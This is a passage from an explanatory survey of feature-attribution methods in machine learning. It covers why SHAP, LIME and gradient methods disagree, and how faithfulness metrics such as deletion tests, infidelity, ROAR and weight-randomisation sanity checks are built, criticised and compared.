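*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a newer study of credit-risk models, found a similar pattern in global rankings. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The two methods' rankings of the eight shared features had a correlation of 0.43 on Kendall's tau, a measure similar to Spearman's. With so few features, this correlation could be due to chance.

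### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs, all explaining the neural network's predictions on COMPAS. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with varying levels of agreement, so this figure is weak evidence of how often methods conflict in practice.

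Whenever participants saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on or answer "it depends", an answer they gave in 38% of cases. They clearly favoured KernelSHAP, choosing it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data.

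None of these reasons involves checking what the model did. People who choose by intuition favour the more plausible explanation, which makes faults especially hard to find, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look strange. One participant saw that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested this could be a sign of bias in the data. Someone who preferred sensible-looking explanations would have discarded that clue.

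Nineteen participants also described their own work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreements between explanations in it. Seven of the 14 resolved them with personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. The other two proposed measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. The paper reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, but that is 12 of the 14 people who had encountered disagreements.

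### Why correct explanations can differ

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong, although participants often looked for the better method. Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, and argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct until someone has settled those choices.

One reason two methods can disagree, even about a very simple model, is that they use different baselines. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to its refusal score for every £1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes £10,000. Compared with somebody who has no debt, her debt contributes +0.20. Compared with an average applicant, who owes £12,000, it contributes −0.04. One of Krishna's interviewees called opposite signs for the same feature "a clear disagreement", but both numbers here are correct.

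Methods also treat correlated features differently. Suppose a model returns 1 for people with a high income, who make up half the data, and 0 for everyone else. The data also contain an exact copy of the income feature, which the model ignores. For someone with a high income, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so a Shapley method divides the difference of 0.5 among the features.

If the method fills in missing features independently of the known ones, income receives 0.5 and its copy receives 0, because changing the copy never changes the output. If the method uses everything the known features imply about the missing ones, either feature reveals the income. Whichever comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each 0.25. Filling in features independently shows which ones the model uses, but it requires running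 the model on records where income differs from its copy, which can't occur in real data. Using the known features avoids those records and shows which features carry information about the output, but it gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

Finally, some methods measure a local slope and others a total contribution. The OR model, which returns 1 if either of two features is 1, can be written as

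$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 - x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 1 - x_1$$

At (1,1) both slopes are 0, so gradient times input gives 0 and 0. The Shapley values with a baseline of (0,0) are 0.5 and 0.5. The slopes show that the output has levelled off, while the Shapley values divide the output's whole rise from 0 to 1 between the two inputs. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 and 0.5, because each slope falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) and so averages 0.5.

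The gradient has another weakness when features are yes/no. Adding $x_1(1 - x_1)$ to the formula changes none of the four possible outputs, because this term is 0 whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1. The Shapley values therefore stay the same, but the slope for $x_1$ at (1,1) changes from 0 to −1. This happens because the gradient depends on how the formula behaves at values between 0 and 1, which never occur.

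The difference between slopes and contributions may also explain some conflicts between LIME and SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how both change when numerical features such as age are grouped into bins. The correlation between the change in age's attribution and the change in the model's prediction was 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP, but only about 0.10 for LIME. A weak correlation would be expected if LIME's weights are slopes, since a general rise in the output can go into the linear model's intercept without changing the weights. However, LIME's results were also 2.5 to 4.6 times as variable as SHAP's, and the noise may have hidden a real effect.

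### Combining the explanations

If several methods disagree, a team could average their results. In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) convert each method's attributions to ranks, because the raw numbers are on different scales, and average the ranks. They also propose a weighted version that gives more influence to methods that agree with the others.

Averaging the ranks doesn't settle the loan example. Income is first in A and second in B, debt is the reverse, and both average 1.5. Weighting each method by its agreement with the others can't break the tie, because two methods agree with each other equally. With more methods, this weighting favors those that are similar. A team that ran the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP would probably give most weight to the first two, which Krishna and colleagues found to agree because they measure nearly the same thing. An average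 of slopes and contributions also doesn't answer either of the questions that the separate methods answer.

Pirie and colleagues tested their approach by using the combined importances to weight features in a simple predictor that works from similar past cases. They reasoned that good importances should preserve or improve its performance. But this tests whether the features are useful for the task. If a model relies on useless features, a faithful explanation of it would make the predictor worse.

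Another option is to show only the top features on which two methods agree in sign. In the loan example, this would leave income and debt but hide the possible effect of age.

### Splitting the data into simpler regions

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) try to remove a cause of disagreement. They break a model's output into a constant, an effect for each feature alone, and interactions between features. They then compare SHAP with two older methods. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average output as one feature varies, and permutation feature importance (PFI) measures what happens when noise replaces a feature. The methods differ, for example, on the OR model at (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), where each feature has an effect of 1 alone and their interaction is −1.

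| Method | What it does with the interaction | Value for each feature | What the value means in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | Leaves it out | 1 | Effect of switching the feature on while the other is off |
| SHAP | Splits it evenly | 0.5 | Average effect over both orders |
| PFI | Gives all of it to each feature | 0 | Effect of having the feature on while the other is already on |

When the three methods use the same background data, they agree on any model without interactions, so if their local explanations conflict, the model must contain interactions. Because this disagreement reveals something about the model, Sarpong and Commey's statement is too strong here when they write that disagreement between methods with different choices reflects the choices and not the model.

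Laberge and colleagues use a decision tree to split the data into regions where interactions are weaker, and explain the model separately in each. One of their datasets records hourly bicycle rentals. Over the whole dataset, PFI ranked "working day" second in importance and SHAP ranked it fourth, while PDP gave it no importance. The methods disagreed because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. The hour has its largest effects at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. All the trees first split the data into working days and other days.

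The researchers tested the approach on 60 models across six datasets. Their trees reduced disagreement more than random splits or an ordinary decision tree fitted to the models' outputs did. The comparison with the ordinary tree was an important control because the measure of disagreement shrinks whenever the attributions shrink. The ordinary tree produced the smallest attributions but not the least disagreement.

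Splitting the data also changes what the explanations compare. For random forests on the Adult Income data, which Kaur and colleagues used in their experiment, every tree first separated married people from unmarried people. The explanations then compare a married person only with other married people, so they can't show how much being married added to the prediction. Laberge and colleagues therefore want users to see the splits as well as the attributions, and they acknowledge that several regions take more effort to understand than one ranking. Splitting also doesn't resolve disagreements that have other causes. In the debt example, which had no interactions, the methods disagreed because they used different baselines.

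### Choosing a method by the question

Han and colleagues (2022) looked further into why methods disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, the paper treats explanation methods as ways to approximate the model's function, so choosing a method means choosing which mathematical properties to keep. This suggests that a data scientist should decide what she wants to know and then pick a method suited to it. To learn how the score responds to a small change in income, she needs a slope. To learn why one applicant's score differs from the average applicant's, she needs contributions measured against the average applicant. To learn whether an applicant would still qualify after losing one requirement, she can run the model without it.

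This is the best of the proposed responses because it treats the conflicting numbers as answers to different questions. But it requires a precise question, and "why did the model refuse her?" could mean any of the three. A lender could also abuse it by computing both explanations in the loan example and disclosing only B, which doesn't mention age. Choosing the method and baseline before seeing any results would make this harder, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

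### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that their explanations are right when the methods share a design choice, because they can then have the same faults. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on altered inputs, some of which are unlike anything in the real data. If the model behaves oddly on those inputs, both explanations can be misleading in the same way.

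Two methods can agree perfectly and still not answer the user's question. At (1,1), integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign 0.5 to each feature, whether the model is AND or OR, so comparing the methods would not help the user tell the two models apart.

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a neural network's training objective. According to Laberge and colleagues, this tends to make the network more linear. That may be a good reason to prefer the new network, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original one was faithful. To find that out, a team has to compare each explanation with the original model's behaviour, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that the metrics for this comparison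 also conflict.

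## How can an explanation be tested when the right answer is unknown?

A team can test an explanation without knowing the right one, because some consequences of a faithful explanation are easy to check. If a dog's head is the main reason a model labels a photograph "dog", covering the head should change the output more than covering the grass around it. If an explanation depends on what the model has learned, it should change when the team scrambles the model's learned parameters. Researchers have devised many metrics based on checks like these. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

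### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test checks the order in which an explanation ranks the features:

1. Rank the features from the largest attribution to the smallest.
2. Set the top feature to its baseline, run the model and record the output.
3. Set the next feature to its baseline as well, and continue until every feature is at the baseline.
4. Plot the output against the number of deleted features.

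With a good ranking the output falls early, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion test runs in the opposite direction. The tester starts from the baseline, such as a blurred copy of a photograph, and restores the features in order of importance. Sarpong and Commey explain that a faithful attribution should make the prediction rise quickly, which gives a large area. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the output after $k$ of $d$ steps, the area under either curve is

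$$A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

For the input (1,1) and a baseline of (0,0), the OR model has Shapley attributions of 0.5 and 0.5. Deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1, which suggests that neither feature matters and that the attributions are wrong. The deletion curve (1, 1, 0) and the insertion curve (0, 1, 1) both have an area of 0.75, which is a poor score for deletion but a good one for insertion. The AND model has the same attributions, but its area is 0.25 on both tests, which is good for deletion and poor for insertion.

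None of these scores is evidence about the explanation, because the two features are interchangeable and every ranking produces the same curves. Deletion and insertion scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing rankings of the same features for the same prediction. A better score shows that one ranking puts the features whose removal changes the output nearer the top. It can't show that the sizes of the attributions are right, because only their order affects the curve.

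### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

To test the sizes as well, a tester can delete groups of features and compare two numbers for each group: the sum of its attributions and the fall in the model's output. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between these numbers over many groups $S$:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{-S})\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{-S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ at the baseline. For the OR model there are three groups to delete:

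| Features deleted | Sum of attributions | Fall in output | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the sums and the output is 1, a perfect score, but deleting one feature at a time suggested that the explanation was wrong. The two tests disagree because deleting a single feature measures only what it adds while the other is still present, and the OR model's output changes only when both are deleted.

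The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table contains only two distinct pairs of numbers, and two points always lie on a straight line. Attributions of 0.1 and 0.1 would also have a correlation of 1, since correlation ignores scale. The test does detect an uneven split, as attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 would score only 0.59. The score also depends on which groups are included. Adding the empty group, with a sum of 0 and a fall of 0, lowers the correlation for attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.82. Some versions of the test use only groups of one size. With single features, the correlation here would be undefined, because neither the sum nor the fall varies.

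Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures the size of the errors instead of the correlation. The tester draws random changes $I$ to the input, uses the attributions to predict the effect of each change, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

A score of 0 means that the attributions predicted the effect of every tested change exactly. The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so it treats attributions as slopes. A tester who has contributions instead of slopes must first divide each one by the feature's distance from its baseline, which is 1 in the example.

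If the three deletions in the table are equally likely, the infidelity of the Shapley values is the average of the last column, about 0.17. Attributions of 1/3 and 1/3 have a lower infidelity, about 0.11, even though they don't add up to the change in output. If the tester deletes only single features, the best attributions are 0 and 0. So infidelity can show which explanation best predicts the effects of a particular set of changes to the input, but the result depends partly on which changes the tester chooses.

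Measuring the property of interest directly may be clearer. *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores for classification models. Necessity is how often changing a feature, with everything else fixed, changes the model's decision. Sufficiency is how often, in cases with a different decision, giving the feature its original value produces the original decision. In the OR example, each feature has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. In the AND example, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 1/3, if the three inputs with an output of 0 count equally. These scores distinguish the two models, which the Shapley values could not do. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the scores to a model that predicts whether drilling sites contain oil or gas, and found that features LIME or SHAP ranked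 higher did not always have higher necessity or sufficiency.

### Stability under small changes

A stability test changes the input slightly and recomputes the explanation. One common score is the largest change in the attributions within a small distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

A low value means that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. This matters because two applicants whose incomes differ by £10 would reasonably object to being given unrelated reasons for the same decision.

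But a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A method that returned the same attributions for every input would have a perfect stability score and explain nothing. A faithful explanation can also be unstable if the model is unstable. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the model's predictions spiked at age 38, so a faithful explanation for a 38-year-old had to differ sharply from one for a 39-year-old. A stability score is easier to interpret alongside a measure of how much the model's output changed between the same nearby inputs.

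### Inputs the model never saw

Deletion, faithfulness correlation and infidelity all run the model on altered inputs, many of which are unlike normal training data. A photograph may have grey squares over half of it. In a table, setting income to 0 can create an applicant with no income and a large mortgage. If the output changes, the deleted feature may have been important, or the model may be reacting to a strange input.

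Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this second effect can be. They took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, even though the random choice did not target important pixels. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information a network needs, so most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first classifier was trained on.

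A tester can reduce the problem by choosing a gentler replacement, such as a patch from a blurred copy of the same photograph, which keeps the colours and removes only the texture. However, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that different replacements give different measurements, and that no single replacement is the right one.

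### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after each deletion, a procedure they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes an explanation for every training and test image and replaces the 10% of pixels ranked most important in each with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, measures its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeats the process for larger fractions of pixels, up to 90%. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels contained useful information.

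The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The worst possible ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly reduced accuracy, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

The main experiment covered 18 explanation methods and three collections of photographs, and required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did worse than deleting pixels at random and no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. SmoothGrad was no improvement, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging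 them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

ROAR retrains the model after deleting features, so it tests a different model from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR indicates more about how well a method finds the key features of a dataset than about how well it explains the model. In the earlier example, the model uses income and ignores an exact copy of it, so a faithful explanation ranks income first. If a tester deletes income and retrains, the new model can learn from the copy, so accuracy stays the same and the faithful explanation looks wrong. The Shapley variant that splits the credit between income and its copy would score better on ROAR, because deleting its top two features removes both.

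Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that features can be redundant. They argue that if accuracy drops, the original model very likely used the deleted features, and that testing many levels of deletion would reveal redundancy as a sudden fall in accuracy. This argument is reasonable when accuracy drops, but the result is still ambiguous when accuracy stays flat.

### Blurry maps score better

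Another problem is that ROAR gives higher scores to smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports this effect. Its own method scored slightly below two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied the effect systematically, testing two kinds of blurring on three datasets, with nine types of map and three levels of deletion. Ordinary (Gaussian) blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other kind improved it in 74. Blurring a finished heatmap requires no access to the model or the photograph, so it can't add information about what the model does, and the improvement must come from something else.

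The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another, so a network can recover from scattered holes but not from the loss of a whole region. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a collection of bird photographs at random, without using the model, and then retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted a single rectangle. The shape of the deleted area may also explain some of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these two tended to remove whole objects.

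Song and colleagues also give a small example in which a worse explanation gets a better score. The correct label always equals the first of two features. Some models' maps mark the first feature as important, and others' maps mark the second. Replacing every map with one that marks the first feature leaves the maps with no information about which model they came from. But deletion then always removes the feature that determines the label, so the ROAR score improves.

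A later variant, ROAD ("remove and debias"), addresses a different flaw. The outline of the deleted area can reveal the label, as when a bird-shaped hole shows that the photograph contained a bird. ROAD changes the removal step to reduce this leak, but blurry maps still have an advantage. Ordinary blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues don't advise against either test, but they recommend reporting how smooth each map is beside its score. They also caution that they tested only images, where the arrangement of pixels matters a great deal.

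### Randomising the model's weights

The tests so far alter the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the model instead. A neural network calculates its output in a series of layers, whose learned parameters are called weights. They computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer as well, and continued towards the input, recomputing the map each time, until no learned weights remained. If the map stays the same throughout, the method does not depend on what the model learned and cannot help to debug the model.

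"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test that randomises the data. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method explains a CT scan the same way whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining the relation between scans and diagnoses.

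The gradient and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed. These maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector, which can make them convincing, since people expect an explanation of "bird" to highlight the bird's edges.

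The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The signs of their attributions became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the bird remained visible in the map, and the maps were still very similar to the originals by measures that ignored sign. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the outline of the input remains even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge whether an explanation depends on the model.

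Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the user's task. For example, scrambling a network's weights would generally change the Shapley values, but replacing the OR model with the AND model would not. Adebayo and colleagues offer a more general principle that covers this case, which is to reject a method if its explanations stay the same when the model changes in a way that the task depends on noticing.

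### Disputes over the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may come from the images. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both highlight it and both be right. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed the test.

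This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, but the evidence is mostly example maps and doesn't show that the method is faithful on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that if the plain gradient and guided backpropagation can both pass, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

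Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods, first because noisy maps can score well. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by structural similarity, which depends on how far two maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise don't vary together, so a method that returned random numbers would appear highly sensitive to the model and get an excellent score. The gradient of a deep network resembles noise, which may partly explain why it does well on the test.

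Their second argument is that randomising a network's top layers doesn't create an entirely new model. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the model respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the model had changed little, a faithful explanation should have stayed similar.

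Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on the weight test, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when they covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, draws the opposite lesson from a similar conflict, arguing that methods which fail the weight test cannot help users understand a model, however well they do on other metrics. The covering test can't settle this disagreement, because it uses unnatural images, as Binder and colleagues admit. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, also did well on tests of this kind in Hooker's experiments.

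Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the explanation at all, not to compare methods that pass.

### How researchers use the weight test now

Papers from 2026 mostly follow this advice. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to explanations of a weather-forecasting model and found that the maps collapsed once the whole network was randomized. It treats passing the test as necessary for trustworthy attributions, but not as enough to establish their scientific validity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test to complement other checks and cites its shortcomings. One method it examined produced almost identical maps before and after the last three layers of a network were randomized (rank correlation of about 1.00).

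Researchers have also become more careful about how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures gave very different results for the same method. After full randomisation, its maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a bad failure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is more informative here because smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

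*REPEAT* (2024) describes a newer version of the test that doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. The tester measures how disordered the explanations are for the trained model and for a fully random one, and calculates the relative rise from the first to the second. The random model's explanations are expected to be more scattered. This should deal with the problem of noise, since a method that returns random numbers is equally disordered in both cases and shows no rise. But the test assumes that a trained model's explanation ought to be focused, and if a model relies on many scattered pixels, a faithful explanation of it would be scattered too.

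## Can the tests of explanations themselves be trusted?

Different metrics often give conflicting results for the same explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared metrics for local explanations of models that classify tabular data and found that they conflicted, which leaves users unsure how to pick the most faithful explanation. Some conflict is harmless, because not all metrics measure faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues sort their 41 groups of metrics by seven properties, including brevity and efficiency, and a brief explanation may not be faithful. Conflict is more worrying when the metrics are all supposed to measure faithfulness.

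Without a ground truth, nobody can check directly whether a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. It is easier to check whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains that a metric must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

### Consistency from one image to the next

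Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed measures of reliability from psychological testing. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They explained its predictions on all 10,000 test images with four methods: gradient size, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network's layers. They included an edge detector as a control because it does not use the model.

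They scored the maps with three tests:

- **Highest first** is the ordinary deletion test.
- **Lowest first** deletes the bottom-ranked pixels first. The output should fall slowly.
- **One at a time** deletes single pixels and correlates each pixel's attribution with the fall in output.

Each test was run twice, once replacing deleted pixels with the average colour and once with random colours. In the highest-first test, gradient times input came top with the average colour and SHAP came top with random colours. The lowest-first test reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, SHAP third and gradient times input last. In the one-at-a-time test, every method had an average score close to zero.

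Tomsett and colleagues found two likely reasons for the reversal. First, the edge detector ranks plain areas last, and painting a plain area in the average colour removes little information. Second, SHAP and gradient times input give negative attributions to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the lowest-first test deletes those pixels first. Deleting them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so on those images the output could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than a random order.

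The researchers also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48, with the edge detector included. The tests ranked the edge detector more consistently than the real methods, and without it the values ranged from 0.04 to 0.37.

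The low alphas mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its explanation of a particular image is faithful. They don't prove that a test is invalid, because the best method may really differ between images. A high alpha wouldn't prove validity, since a test that ranked methods alphabetically for every image would have an alpha of 1.

The tests also differed on which images a given method had explained well. The correlation between scores on the highest-first and one-at-a-time tests ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the size of the gradient. For SHAP, the highest-first and lowest-first scores had a correlation of 0.77, but this seems to indicate conflict, because a large fall in output is good on the first test and bad on the second. Perhaps the output for some images falls quickly whichever pixels the tester deletes. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied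 a single model, so their results show only that metrics can be unreliable.

### More agreement about averages

A much larger study found more agreement. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on four models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts. The eight datasets covered classifying documents, labelling the words in them and answering questions about them. Nine of the 17 metrics measured faithfulness, and the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings from each pair of these nine.

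| Faithfulness metric | What it tests | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Two deletion scores, an insertion score, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimation | Whether the output changes as the attributions predict when features are removed or restored | Strong within this group |
| Sensitivity-N | Whether the attributions of a random group add up to the fall in output when the group is removed | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
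| Monotonicity correlation | Whether features with larger attributions have larger effects | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity | Whether the attributions predict the effect of replacing the input with a noisy baseline | None |
| Monotonicity | Whether the output rises at every step as features are restored, least important first | None |

The last two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, couldn't tell most of the methods apart, so Saifullah and colleagues judged both unsuitable for ranking methods in this setting. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because a single small dip makes it 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention. However, Sensitivity-N is a form of infidelity in which the tester removes groups of features instead of using the noisy baseline, and it agreed moderately with the other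 metrics. This suggests the problem was probably how the input was changed, not the formula for infidelity.

The agreement within the strong group is weaker evidence than it looks because the metrics overlap. Both deletion scores come from the same curves, the insertion score uses a similar procedure in reverse, and all five metrics used the same baselines and the same grouping of features. If those baselines produce strange inputs, all five can be wrong together. Saifullah and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing the baselines that reduced the models' performance least when substituted for random parts of the input.

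These metrics also give higher scores to explanation methods that resemble them. Faithfulness estimation removes each group of features in turn and correlates the fall in output with the group's attribution. Feature ablation, one of the 13 methods, removes the same groups and reports the fall in output as the attribution, so it should score almost perfectly on this metric whatever the model does. Occlusion does nearly the same with a sliding window. These two methods scored considerably higher than the rest on faithfulness estimation, and occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. This result is useful to someone who wants to know what happens when one part of a document is missing, but it is weaker evidence that occlusion is best for other questions.

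The two studies also measured agreement differently. Tomsett and colleagues compared scores on individual images, while Saifullah and colleagues averaged each method's scores over a dataset before ranking the methods. Metrics can rank methods the same way on average and still give conflicting scores to most individual explanations.

The three methods with the best average rankings across all the criteria disagreed about what the models relied on. One of the models, LayoutLMv3, uses a document's text, its layout and an image of the page. When it classified scanned documents, patches of the page image made up 18% of the most important features according to integrated gradients, 59% according to occlusion and 83% according to the model's raw attention weights. Attention weights can't measure the importance of layout separately in this model, which may explain part of the gap.

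### What conflicting criteria measure

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the criteria conflict because an explanation can be read in several ways. Suppose an explanation highlights two words in a text. This could mean that the model's answer depends on those words, or that those words alone are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim by removing the highlighted words and measuring how far the model's score falls. A large fall supports the claim. Sufficiency, as used here, tests the second by removing everything else, so a small fall supports it.

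Their proof that such criteria can conflict uses a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations, and in each one the two features with the largest attributions count as highlighted:

| Attributions | Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
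|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best of the three on one criterion. The first has an infidelity of 0 because the test removes one feature at a time and the attributions exactly match the effects of doing so. But it does badly on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 without the others. Removing features 3 and 4 together therefore lowers the score from 20 to 1, although removing either one alone has little effect. Every number in the table is exact, so none of this is due to measurement error.

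Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion by three choices:

1. **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to run the model on.
2. **Assessment:** which response supports the explanation. It could be a large fall in the score, a small one, or one of the size that the attributions predict.
3. **Aggregation:** how to combine the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

They rewrite eight published criteria in this form, which makes it easier to see where two criteria differ. For example, comprehensiveness and a common deletion score assess each comparison in the same way and take an average, but comprehensiveness removes one set of features, while the deletion score removes larger and larger sets.

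### The reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit refusals, where explanations have legal consequences. A US lender that refuses somebody credit must send a notice stating the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the notice has to be faithful to the model. The interpretation doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the reasons.

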